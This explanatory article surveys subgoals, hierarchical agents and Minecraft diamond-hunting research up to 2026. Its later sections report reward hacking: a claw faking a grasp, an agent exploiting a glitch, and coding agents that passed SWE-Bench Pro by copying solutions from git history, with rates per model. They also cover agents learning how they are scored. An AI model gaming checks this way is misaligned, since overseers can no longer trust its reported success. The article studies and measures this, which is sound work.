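where $s_0$ is the starting state. $V(s_0, g)$ measures *achievability*, since it is higher for goals that the agent can reach quickly. $\sigma(s_0, g)$ measures *novelty*. The second bracket measures *relevance*, which is how close the practice goal seems to be to the target. In the experiments, Diaz-Bone and colleagues used $\sigma(s_0, g)$ in both brackets because the other uncertainty made no significant difference.

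Here is an invented example for a maze, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. The fifth column gives each goal's score based on achievability and novelty alone.

| Practice goal | Steps from start | $\sigma$ | Steps from there to target | Score without relevance | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 20 | 2 | 90 | −18 | −81 |
| Edge of explored area, far side from target | 30 | 15 | 120 | −15 | −96 |
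| Edge of explored area, near side to target | 30 | 15 | 70 | −15 | −51 |

If the score leaves out relevance, the two places at the edge tie, so the agent would explore in both directions. The full score clearly favours the place nearer the target.

During training, the algorithm also raises $\alpha$ to favour easier practice goals when the agent misses too many, and lowers it when the agent reaches too many. Training worked best when the agent reached about half of its practice goals.

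At first, the agent has never been near the target, so its estimates of the remaining distance are poor. They improve as it learns routes between other places and gets closer to the target. But a rough sense of direction may be enough. In a separate test that measured relevance by straight-line distance, the agent solved mazes that undirected methods couldn't, even with substantial random errors in the target's position.

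Directing an agent toward its target matters most when there are many other places it could explore. With ten cells per dimension, a two-dimensional space has 100 cells and a six-dimensional one has a million. Diaz-Bone and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of episodes their method needs grows in proportion to the distance to the target and does not depend on the size of the space. One assumption is that the values are a linear function of known features, which is unlikely to hold exactly for a neural network that is still learning.

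In experiments with randomly generated mazes, DISCOVER reached the target in up to six dimensions, while undirected methods could eventually reach it in two but consistently failed in more than three. DISCOVER also learned faster than the other ways of choosing goals at getting a simulated four-legged robot across a maze and at moving a cube past obstacles with a robot arm.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested agents that had no practice goals, including some with curiosity bonuses. None of them reached the target within the training budget, even in the easier versions of the tasks. The agents with curiosity bonuses explored faster than the others, but not in any particular direction.

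These results are good evidence that directed practice works when the goal is a position. In all of these tasks, a program could measure the distance between the current state and the goal, and the agents received exact positions and joint angles instead of images. Nobody has to choose the practice goals, but the designer still has to provide a way to measure that distance.

### A manager and a worker

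DISCOVER sets one practice goal per episode, while a *hierarchical* agent changes its target many times within an episode. Its manager policy sets the targets, and its worker policy chooses the actions.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, a hierarchical agent that learns from images. A learned world model turns each image, together with what came before it, into a list of 1,024 numbers. The manager sets a target, which is another such list. Choosing 1,024 numbers at once would be too hard for the manager in the sparsest tasks, so a second network compresses each list into eight choices with eight options each. That still allows about 17 million different targets.

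Director repeats the following cycle every eight steps:

1. The manager looks at the current state and makes the eight choices.
2. The network expands these choices into a target of 1,024 numbers.
3. The worker acts for eight steps and earns a reward at each step for how similar its state is to the target.

The manager's reward is the task reward plus an exploration bonus with a weight of 0.1. The worker receives neither and learns to reach whatever target the manager sets, so it needs no information about the task. Both policies train on imagined sequences from the world model. The manager can choose targets far more than eight steps away, and it often learned to pick the most distant ones the worker could reach.

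The hardest 3D test was the Egocentric Ant Maze. The agent controls a four-legged robot, the "ant", by applying forces to its joints 50 times a second. It sees a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels and senses its own body. It earns a reward only while it is at the goal, and an episode lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute. Earlier ant-maze experiments had made the task easier by giving the agent its coordinates or a view from above, and by rewarding it according to its distance from the goal.

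Hafner and colleagues used four mazes of increasing size and trained each agent five times. Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four. Dreamer, a similar agent with no manager, succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore, which adds an exploration bonus to a single policy, made some progress in that maze, but its movements were so erratic that the robot often flipped over. It did not learn to solve the larger mazes either.

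In a further test, Director needed the exploration bonus to learn the ant maze, but only the manager benefited from it. When the worker received a bonus too, its leg movements became chaotic and it learned less well. Exploring a maze means trying different corridors, which is much easier if the ant can already walk.

The world model can turn targets back into images, so researchers can see the targets the manager sets. In one maze, the manager first chose a view of a purple wall in the middle, then the object marking the goal, then the brown wall behind that object. These walls had different colours to help the agent find its way, and the goal was always in the same place. The experiment therefore shows that Director can discover a long route, but not that it can navigate a new maze.

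A two-level hierarchy still faces the problem of a long horizon. If the manager sets a target every $c$ steps in an episode of $H$ steps, it makes $H/c$ decisions, and the worker has to cover $c$ steps each time. In a diamond hunt of 24,000 steps, the manager would make 3,000 decisions with $c = 8$. With $c = 240$, it would make only 100, but each would set the worker a task 30 times as long.

*DHRL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this trade-off by placing a graph between the two levels. The graph records places the agent has visited and links those it can travel between in a few steps. The manager can then choose a distant target, and a standard route-finding algorithm gives the worker a series of nearby waypoints. Like hindsight relabelling, though, this method needs a rule for extracting the achieved goal from the state.

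### Subgoals in people's words

People can describe in words steps that would be hard to express as positions or images. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) used such descriptions to train an agent in a 3D world built with the Unity game engine. The agent had to get a golden apple from behind a gate, which it could open by placing an object of the right colour on a sensor.

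In the two harder tasks, the agent had to look around before it acted. In one, many objects could serve as the key, and the agent couldn't see the sensor's colour from its starting point. In the other, both gates had apples behind them, but only one gate had a matching key. The keys were on a different level from the gates, so the agent couldn't try them all.

The researchers recorded pairs of people doing these and other tasks. The Setter knew the goal and typed instructions, and the Solver controlled the character. A low-level agent learned to follow instructions by imitating Solvers, and its network then stayed fixed. A high-level agent learned to write the instructions, partly by imitating Setters and partly from the reward for the task. It wrote one every eight steps.

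People supplied the language for the subgoals, and the high-level agent learned from the task reward which subgoals to use. The low-level agent could follow only the kind of instructions people had given, so the two agents couldn't develop a private code.

The hierarchical agent learned all four tasks. A single-level agent with access to the same recordings learned only the two easier ones. The high-level agent was trained with both imitation and reward, and with only one of them, it learned none of the tasks within the training budget. Some of the high-level agent's instructions seem to have corrected the low-level agent's mistakes. For example, "Drop it" was more common in the harder tasks.

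This approach suits abstract goals better than relabelling does, because no program has to check whether the agent has done what each sentence says. The low-level agent earns no reward, and the high-level agent earns reward only from the task. But the method needs people who can already do the task, and the recordings included the four tasks used in the test.

### A hundred thousand practice tasks

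An agent that practises in a single maze may learn to solve only that maze. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a Minecraft agent on about 100,000 tasks generated by a program. SIMA 2 instead uses a model to propose tasks in response to the situation.

For each task, the program picks a random place in a random world and puts objects or animals there. It takes a picture from one position, marks one object in it as the target, and starts the agent somewhere else. The agent receives the marked picture and an instruction to approach, break, use or hunt the target, which may be out of sight. The program checks the simulator's record of the object and rewards only the outcome.

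The agent first learned by imitating recordings and then practised on the generated tasks. Its average success rate rose from 7% to 28%, and its success rate at shooting animals with a bow rose from less than 1% to 28%. Agents that skipped imitation failed. Agents that could drift too far from the imitated policy improved at first but later collapsed.

Cai and colleagues controlled task difficulty through the distance to the target. For breaking objects, they compared training only on hard tasks, about 60 blocks away, to training on an equal mixture of tasks at 20, 40 and 60 blocks. The agent learned faster from the mixture, even though only a third of its tasks were hard. The tasks didn't need to progress from easy to hard, because the agent could manage some of them at every stage.

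The researchers also gave the same training to an agent that received its goals in words, but its success rate stayed near zero. A phrase such as "break the chest" doesn't indicate where an unseen chest is, while a picture may include a hill the agent can see from where it stands. Words worked well for Ahuja and colleagues because their high-level agent could issue a new instruction every eight steps as the view changed.

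Some of what the agent learned carried over to places it had never trained in. It did better there than the imitation-only agent at collecting fruit in DeepMind Lab, at a rescue task in a realistic Unreal Engine world, and at driving a small robot car towards objects in a real room. In the real ball-finding task, reinforcement learning raised success by up to 41%. The car still sometimes hit obstacles, and it often failed when the target was further away.

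These results support practising on many different tasks, though the tasks all involved finding and acting on one marked object. An agent that gets better at them has learned skills it can use in a long job, but not how to plan one.

### Changing what the agent sees

The designer can also make the environment more informative during training without changing the goal or the rewards. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) did this in *Environments as Scaffold* for language models that use text and software tools. In one simulated science task, the agent has to test whether something conducts electricity and may waste its attempt searching a classroom. The modified environment adds a hint to enter the laboratory. The agent still earns its reward only for completing the task.

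Yuan and colleagues used two kinds of hint. The hints were suggested actions until halfway through training, then extra facts about the situation, such as how much of the task was complete. Each hint appeared only half of the time, and the researchers tested the agents on new tasks without hints.

Training with hints raised the average score by 2.82 percentage points across two models and three learning algorithms. The gain was small but appeared in all six comparisons. But when a user's request left out necessary information, one of the models scored 34% after training with hints and 41% after training without them, perhaps because it had learned to act on whatever it was given instead of asking. On AppWorld, a harder set of tasks, the agents never earned a reward even with hints.

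None of these experiments used a 3D world. In Minecraft, a similar method might show the agent an arrow to the nearest cave in half of its training episodes. The arrow wouldn't make caves rewarding in themselves, but the designer would have to check that the agent could still find a cave without it.

### When a subgoal becomes the goal

A reward for reaching a subgoal is a substitute for the long-term goal, so it can lead to reward hacking, as can any other reward for progress. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximises a substitute reward while degrading or bypassing the real objective.

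Director's worker had such a problem at the design stage. An obvious way to compare a state with a target is *cosine similarity*, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction and ignores their lengths. But this encourages the worker to stay in states whose numbers are all close to zero, because a tiny movement from there can point in any direction. It could then match each new target almost at once without getting anywhere. Hafner and colleagues changed the reward to

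$$r = \frac{g \cdot s}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s \rVert)$$

where $g$ is the target and $s$ is the worker's state. If the target has length 5, a state that points the same way but has length 1 now earns 0.2 instead of 1.

The content of a target can also be a problem. In the game Pong, the target set by Director's manager was often just an image with a higher score on the display. In a DeepMind Lab maze, the target was the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and jumps to a new place. In a blog post of the same title, Hafner (2022) adds that in a game about stepping on coloured pads in the right order, the manager used the on-screen record of the pads already pressed.

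These targets worked because the agent could change the display only by playing well. If it could produce the same image another way, the worker would get the same reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a simulated claw that people rewarded for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

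In Director, the manager gets no reward when the worker reaches a target. If the worker satisfies a target in a useless way, the manager doesn't benefit and can learn to choose another. This gives some protection, which would disappear if the designer also rewarded the manager for each target reached. In the ant maze, the manager chooses 375 targets per episode, so at 0.1 for each one reached, trivial targets could earn it 37.5 before discounting, far more than a single success reward of 1. The manager's exploration bonus is still a second objective, as it would be in an agent with one policy.

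Hindsight relabelling and DISCOVER instead protect the final goal by making the goal part of the policy's input. Reaching a practice goal counts as success only when that goal is the input, so an agent told to reach the target gains nothing by stopping halfway. The language agent's worker has no reward to exploit because it no longer learns, and enriched feedback adds no reward. If the designer has to reward subgoals directly, they should reward each one only once per episode or use a reward of the form that the shaping theorem allows.

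To find out whether a subgoal has become an end in itself, the designer can first measure success on the original task and leave out every reward for subgoals. If the subgoal rewards rise during training while task success stays flat, the agent may be collecting them for their own sake. But it may also be stuck at the next step, so the designer needs tests that separate these explanations:

- Start the agent beyond the subgoal, with the final goal in view. An agent that goes back to the purple wall before it approaches the goal has probably learned to seek the wall.
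- Put a copy of the subgoal in a dead end. A worker may reasonably go there if the manager asks for a purple wall, but the manager should change its target when no progress follows.
- Make the subgoal unnecessary, for example by leaving the gate open, and see whether the agent still fetches the key.
- Remove hints and subgoal rewards, train a little longer on the task reward alone, and see whether the behaviour changes.

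An agent could also fail one of these tests through incompetence. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates an earlier definition of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that departs from the intended one in new situations. Under this definition, the agent must earn a low true reward and must seem more to be pursuing some goal than acting aimlessly. The definition doesn't set a threshold for "low", so the designer should run an agent that acts at random through the same tests. If the trained agent returns to the purple wall in 90 of 100 attempts and the random agent does so in 5, the trained agent is competently pursuing the wrong target.

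## Getting a diamond in Minecraft, one goal from 2019 to 2026

Researchers have used getting a diamond in Minecraft as a test of long-term goals since at least 2019. The criterion for success has hardly changed, but the rewards, human data and controls have changed a great deal, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean a better agent.

The player starts in a random world with nothing and has to work through this chain:

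1. Chop a tree for logs and turn them into planks.
2. Make sticks and a crafting table from the planks.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table and use it to mine cobblestone.
4. Make a stone pickaxe and a furnace from the cobblestone.
5. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe and smelt it into ingots in the furnace.
6. Make an iron pickaxe from three ingots and two sticks.
7. Dig deep underground and mine a diamond.

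Hafner and colleagues measure progress by twelve items along this chain: log, planks, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, furnace, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond.

### The MineRL competitions

MineRL is a research version of Minecraft with a dataset of more than 800 hours of recorded human play (over 60 million steps). Between 2019 and 2021, its organisers ran competitions for agents that could learn the diamond task from such recordings and a limited amount of practice. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) still uses the task. An attempt lasts 15 minutes, and the agent earns reward for milestone items as well as the diamond.

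Unlike a human player, the agent also receives a list of its inventory and can craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu. Even with this help, the best earlier agents that Baker and colleagues found in 2022 got a diamond in only about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes.

### Video PreTraining

Baker and colleagues gave their agent the ordinary mouse and keyboard, which makes exploration much harder. To collect one log, an agent must press the attack button 60 times in a row. If it presses the button at random half of the time, its chance of doing this is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion.

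To get past this, they first trained the agent to imitate people. The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded about 2,000 hours of play by contractors, including every key press and mouse movement. They used these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers an action from the frames before and after it. The model got 90.6% of key presses right. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

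This policy could chop trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Training it further to imitate videos from the first minutes of a game multiplied its rate by about 2.5. Reinforcement learning began only after this step, with the diamond pickaxe as the final goal.

The agent earned a reward for every item in the chain, with smaller rewards for items it needed in bulk and larger ones for items near the end. OpenAI said it rewarded these milestones "to make this task tractable". Each episode lasted 10 minutes.

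The researchers also added a penalty for moving too far from the imitated policy. The agent had seen people smelt iron, but it would need that skill only after it had learned many earlier steps, and by then training could have erased it. The results show how much the starting policy and the penalty mattered:

| Start of reinforcement learning | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|
| Random policy | A few sticks, but never logs reliably |
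| Imitation of all videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Further imitation of early-game videos | Everything, including some diamond pickaxes |
| The same, without the penalty | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent in the third row made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, got a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players who had the same goal and 20 minutes to reach it got these items 57%, 15% and 12% of the time.

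A milestone reward can only guide an agent that sometimes reaches the milestone, as the missing iron ingots in the second row suggest. The agent had the ore and the furnace, and it would have earned a reward for smelting, but it probably tried smelting too rarely to discover this.

Agents can also collect milestone rewards without properly reaching the milestones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), in its account of this work, describes an agent that used a glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable one.

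### DreamerV3

DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in Nature in 2025), learned to get diamonds without any human recordings. As it plays, it trains a world model to predict the results of its actions, then trains its policy on sequences that the world model generates. This lets it learn more from each hour of real play. DreamerV3 used about 1,400 hours of play, while the reinforcement learning in Video PreTraining used about 194,000.

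The two figures come from very different tasks, though. DreamerV3 had the competition's one-step crafting and a list of its inventory. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, point out that it also had faster mining, which makes it much less difficult to hold down the attack button for long enough. It received a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it got each of the twelve items. So it learned "from scratch" in the sense that it used no human recordings, but people had still chosen the steps to reward.

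### How Dreamer 4 trained

In September 2025 Hafner and colleagues published Dreamer 4, which had the opposite restriction. It could learn from human recordings but could not practise in the game. Designers of physical robots often face the same restriction. The agent saw only the screen and used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Training had three phases.

In the first phase, a world model learned from 2,541 hours of the contractors' play. One network compresses each video frame, and another predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. To test the model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best of the older Minecraft world models. Dreamer 4's model still had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in its imagined inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

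In the second phase, the researchers added a task label to the model's input and trained it to predict the players' actions and rewards for that task. There were 20 tasks:

- *Mine* a log, cobblestone, iron ore, coal or a diamond.
- *Craft* planks, a stick, a crafting table, a furnace, an iron ingot, or a wooden, stone or iron pickaxe.
- *Place* or *open* a crafting table or a furnace.
- *Use* a wooden, stone or iron pickaxe.

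Each task had a sparse reward of 1 for completion and 0 otherwise. The researchers took these rewards from the game events stored with the recordings, so nobody had to watch and label the videos.

The third phase was reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each practice sequence started from a moment in a recording. The policy chose actions, the world model generated what would follow, and the reward predictor learned in the second phase supplied the reward. The algorithm then sorted the imagined steps into a set $D^+$, where the return was at least as high as the estimated value, and a set $D^-$, where it was lower. It trained the policy $\pi$ by minimising

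$$L = \frac{0.5}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{0.5}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{0.3}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}$$

where $N$ is the total number of steps. The first two terms make the actions in $D^-$ less likely and those in $D^+$ more likely. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the imitated one, and so does the same job as the penalty in Video PreTraining. The size of an improvement doesn't affect the formula, so tasks with small returns aren't drowned out by tasks with large ones.

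### The prompts that led to the diamond

None of this training taught Dreamer 4 to plan a diamond hunt. During the tests, a program gave it a fixed sequence of 25 task labels, most with a quantity:

| Stage | Prompts, in order |
|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | Mine 10 logs; craft 20 planks; craft and place a crafting table; craft 4 sticks; craft the pickaxe; use it |
| Stone pickaxe | Mine 3 cobblestone; craft 4 planks; craft and place a crafting table; craft 4 sticks; craft the pickaxe; use it |
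| Iron pickaxe | Mine 3 iron ore and 8 cobblestone; craft 4 planks; craft and place a crafting table; craft a furnace, 3 iron ingots and 2 sticks; craft the pickaxe; use it |
| Diamond | Mine diamonds until the episode ends |

The sequence even specifies whether to carry a crafting table or build a new one at each stage. Ryu and colleagues note that the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't explain how the program decided that a task was finished.

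Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. The next table compares it with two agents that used the same world model but learned only by imitation, one with task labels and one without. The last column shows the imitation-only policy from Video PreTraining after extra training on early-game videos.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation with task labels | Imitation without task labels | Video PreTraining, imitation only |
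|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6% | 97.3% | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1% | 89.4% | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| Iron ore | 66.7% | 62.9% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Iron ingot | 39.5% | 27.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0% | 16.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Diamond | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped, especially late in the chain. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, and only the agent trained with it ever found a diamond. But the task labels helped more with the iron pickaxe, raising the rate from 0.1% to 16.9%. Without them, the agent had to work out from the screen what to do next.

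The diamond rate is based on seven successful episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%. About one in 40 episodes with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues also say that Dreamer 4 beat the imitation-only agent with 100 times less data. This figure compares its 2,541 hours with the 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues collected. Baker and colleagues filtered their video down to about 70,000 hours before training, so the ratio for the data used is closer to 28. Dreamer 4 also had the advantage of the prompts. In comments reported by InfoQ (2025), Hafner said the agent was "still far from human-level play".

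### Agents of 2026

Ryu and colleagues' agent, Mirror, got diamonds more often than Dreamer 4 on the same task. Its video model uses recent frames to generate the next 1.6 seconds of what a good player might see. A smaller network then predicts which key presses and mouse movements would produce that video, and the agent carries them out. With both parts trained on about 3,000 hours of recorded human play, Mirror got a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long episodes (seven of 128). The small number of episodes makes this rate uncertain, but the improvement over Dreamer 4's seven in 1,000 is too large to be chance.

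In a harder version, the smaller network started with no knowledge of which keys did what and learned only from its own play. This works because even a failed attempt is a correct example of what the agent's actions do. If the agent was trying to chop a tree but turned left, the network learns which mouse movement turns the view left. The agent also makes some random moves so that it eventually discovers actions it doesn't know yet. After about 140 hours of play, 72.7% of its episodes reached a stone pickaxe and 15.6% reached an iron one, but none reached a diamond. DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of episodes after the same amount of practice.

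Mirror had no reward, but the researchers gave it subgoals to follow. They used the contractors' game logs to split the videos into 16 subgoals, from wooden log to diamond. During play, a hand-written program checks the inventory, works backwards from the diamond through the recipes, and gives the video model its next subgoal. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent couldn't manage an hour-long task without this program.

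Language models can work out the steps to a goal themselves. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a new world with the single written goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents had no game reward, list of subgoals or assigned roles. They had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

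This task is much longer than getting a diamond, but the agents avoided the hardest part of the other experiments. They acted by writing programs instead of pressing keys, and their software could find paths and reveal blocks behind solid rock. In its general training, Gemini had also learned a great deal about Minecraft from what people had written about the game, including the steps this task requires. The experiment was a single run, so it shows that such a team can succeed but not how often.

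Information about hidden blocks probably helps agents a great deal in getting a diamond. *EviCraft* (2026) tested language-model agents under two sets of rules about the knowledge they could use. Under the harder rules, 82% to 92% of runs reached an iron pickaxe, but only 32% to 40% reached a diamond. Under the easier rules, 76% to 94% reached a diamond. Iron is common and often visible in caves, while diamonds are usually buried. Doubling the time limit under the harder rules raised one model's diamond rate only from 32% to 46%.

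Agents that have to use the screen and the ordinary controls are still weaker. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) combines a planner with a policy for the mouse and keyboard, and reports that the agent can make items such as an iron pickaxe from scratch. *LiveCraft* (2026) tested agents that played from screenshots while the game kept running. It found that the main bottlenecks were perception, control and long-term memory, and that relieving the time pressure was not enough.

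### The attempts compared

| Agent | Rewards or guidance | Human data | Controls | Time per attempt | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agents before Video PreTraining | Milestone rewards | Recorded play | Simplified | 15 minutes | About 0.1% |
| Video PreTraining, 2022 | Reward for each item up to a diamond pickaxe | 2,000 hours with actions, 70,000 hours of video | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
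| DreamerV3, 2023 | Reward for each of 12 items | None | One-step crafting, faster mining | 30 minutes | Some |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | Rewards for 20 tasks, then 25 prompts | 2,541 hours with actions | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | 0.7% |
| Mirror, 2026 | No reward; program chooses among 16 subgoals | About 3,000 hours with actions | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | 5.5% |
| Mirror, learning from its own play | The same | About 3,000 hours of video | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | None |
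| Four Gemini agents, 2026 | No reward; one written goal | General training only | Programs | One run of 27 hours | Within 2 hours |

Diamond rates don't rise steadily with time. Video PreTraining, from 2022, still has the highest rate among the agents that use a mouse and keyboard, even though it had only a sixth of the time that Dreamer 4 and Mirror had to get a diamond. The later records are for learning without practising in the game, whereas Video PreTraining needed far more practice than a physical robot could get.

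### How much of the route people supplied

No agent in the table learned the whole route from a reward for the diamond alone. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested such a reward in Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, and the agent made negligible progress. The same algorithm learned the full sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond when a reward machine also rewarded it for intermediate steps. A language model wrote the reward machine, so no person had to list the steps, but the agent still didn't discover them by itself.

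The results are genuine even with this help, because the agent still has to find trees, avoid lava and search for ore in a world it has never seen. The recipes are the same for every player, so rewarding an iron pickaxe involves little guesswork about the best method. But the experiments are better evidence that agents can carry out a known plan than that they can find one. Hafner and colleagues list "automatically discovering goals to break up long tasks" as future work.

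Planning ahead also helps an agent that has milestone rewards. Tang and colleagues trained a controller similar to DreamerV3 and had a language model give it short written instructions as it played. On the MineRL diamond task, the controller's score rose from 8.2 without instructions to 11.7 with them. This score measures progress along the chain, not how often the agent got a diamond.

The village house has no such recipe. Mirror completed some of the simpler BASALT tasks from videos alone, but it never succeeded at building the house.

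### Redirecting a trained agent with new rewards

An agent that has already learned to make iron tools might need only a new reward to apply those skills to a different goal. Researchers in a later project tried this with the Video PreTraining agent in three experiments.

In the first, the goal was to survive and explore. The agent earned a reward of 0.0002 for each step it stayed alive, 2 for each new patch of ground and 100 for each new type of landscape. It lost 2 for each point of damage and 300 for dying. To give it enough practice in the dark, when monsters appear, the researchers started 70% of episodes at night. The agent got better at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters, and it behaved differently by day and by night. The researchers did not test it exhaustively for unwanted behaviour.

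The goal of the second experiment was to make an iron sword, which needs most of the same steps as an iron pickaxe. Training had five phases, each with rewards for different materials, and each phase started from the policy the previous one had produced. This failed with every setting the researchers tried. The agent either kept its old behaviour or began to wander at random.

In the third, the agent earned a reward of 1 for common items, 5 for more useful ones and 25 for rare ones. The researchers wanted to see whether it would learn to stay alive to collect more. It gathered items well but never learned to eat or build a shelter, and it kept dying of hunger or at night.

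### Did the agent have a goal of its own?

The researchers suggest that the failure with the iron sword came from a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned policy that itself pursues a goal, which may differ from the one the reward expresses. On this account, the agent had learned the goal of imitating human play, and this goal overrode the new rewards. That is possible, but several simpler explanations fit at least as well.

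One possible explanation is that the agent rarely found the new rewards. The researchers say it was unlikely to stumble on the right behaviour by chance. They describe the starting policy in one place as the early-game version and elsewhere as a model trained to get a diamond pickaxe. The difference matters because the early-game version had learned only by imitation and, in Hafner and colleagues' test, got an iron ingot in 0.1% of hour-long episodes. Such an agent would almost never receive a reward for iron. Baker and colleagues' weaker agent similarly never learned to smelt.

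Training was also very short. Each of the five phases lasted 10,000 steps in ten copies of the game. Even if every copy ran for the full 10,000, the total is 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of play. Baker and colleagues used about 28,000 times as many steps.

The old behaviour may also have survived because the researchers, like Baker and colleagues, penalised the policy for moving away from its earlier version. A strong penalty would keep the old behaviour, while a weak one would let the agent forget its skills and wander, and the researchers saw both outcomes. They varied the strength of the penalty and the learning rate over several orders of magnitude, which makes a simple mistake in the settings less likely, but no setting helps much if the agent hardly ever earns the reward.

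The penalties may even have discouraged the agent from trying. It lost 0.1 at every step and 50 for dying, so 25 seconds of play reduced its reward as much as a death did. If dying ended the episode, an agent that expected no rewards for items could lose less by dying early, depending on the discount factor.

The survival experiment is the best evidence that agents like this don't generally resist new goals. In that experiment, the researchers redirected a similar agent using rewards and penalties that it met constantly. The contrast isn't a controlled test, because the goals and the amounts of reward also differed, but it is what one would expect if infrequent rewards were the main problem.

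The collecting experiment can also be explained without a hidden goal. When the agent died, it lost only the items it might have collected later, and the link between eating now and collecting more later is hard to learn. The starting policy had little to build on, as the researchers also concluded. Its earlier reinforcement learning used 10-minute episodes in new Minecraft worlds, which start in the morning with about 10 minutes of daylight, so it had almost no practice at surviving the night.

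A fairer test for a hidden goal would start the agent at a crafting table with the iron and the stick already in its inventory, so that it would often earn the reward for the sword, even by chance. If it still left to dig for diamonds after long training without the penalty for changing, that would be much stronger evidence that it had a goal of its own.

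## Checking which goal the agent has learned

The agent that was supposed to make an iron sword visibly failed, so the researchers knew something was wrong. An agent that succeeds is harder to judge, because a success rate of 95% means only that 95% of its episodes passed the success test. The agent may have found a way to pass without reaching the goal, or it may have changed the reward before the learning algorithm received it. It may also have learned a different goal that led to the same behaviour in every training world. Recordings of training episodes can reveal the first two problems, but the designer needs tests in new situations to detect the third.

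### Passing the test without reaching the goal

R2D3 hacked its reward in a 3D environment by using a bug to hold a door open instead of stacking two blocks. Researchers have measured reward hacking in more detail in software, where agents leave a record of every command. In the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, an agent passes a task if its changes to a program make a set of tests succeed, and fails otherwise. In some tasks, the agent could find the official solution in the project's git history, the stored record of changes to the code.

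Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks to see whether the agents had done the work. One language model judged the record of each attempt, and a second looked for reasons to overturn the verdict. An attempt counted as a violation only if the record showed a specific exploit, evidence that the agent had used it knowingly, and a connection between the exploit and the grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

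The table shows the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which at least one passing attempt was a violation.

| Developer | Model | Tasks with a violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

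Exploitation rose steeply with newer models and then fell even more steeply. Part of the fall at Anthropic came from a change in the set of tasks, since a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. But Fable 5 still had an exploitation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. The models also ran with different software and network access, so the table can't show how much of the change was due to capability.

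Other results from 2025 and 2026 are just as mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, found that the main goal of OpenAI's agents in a July evaluation seemed to be learning how it was scored.

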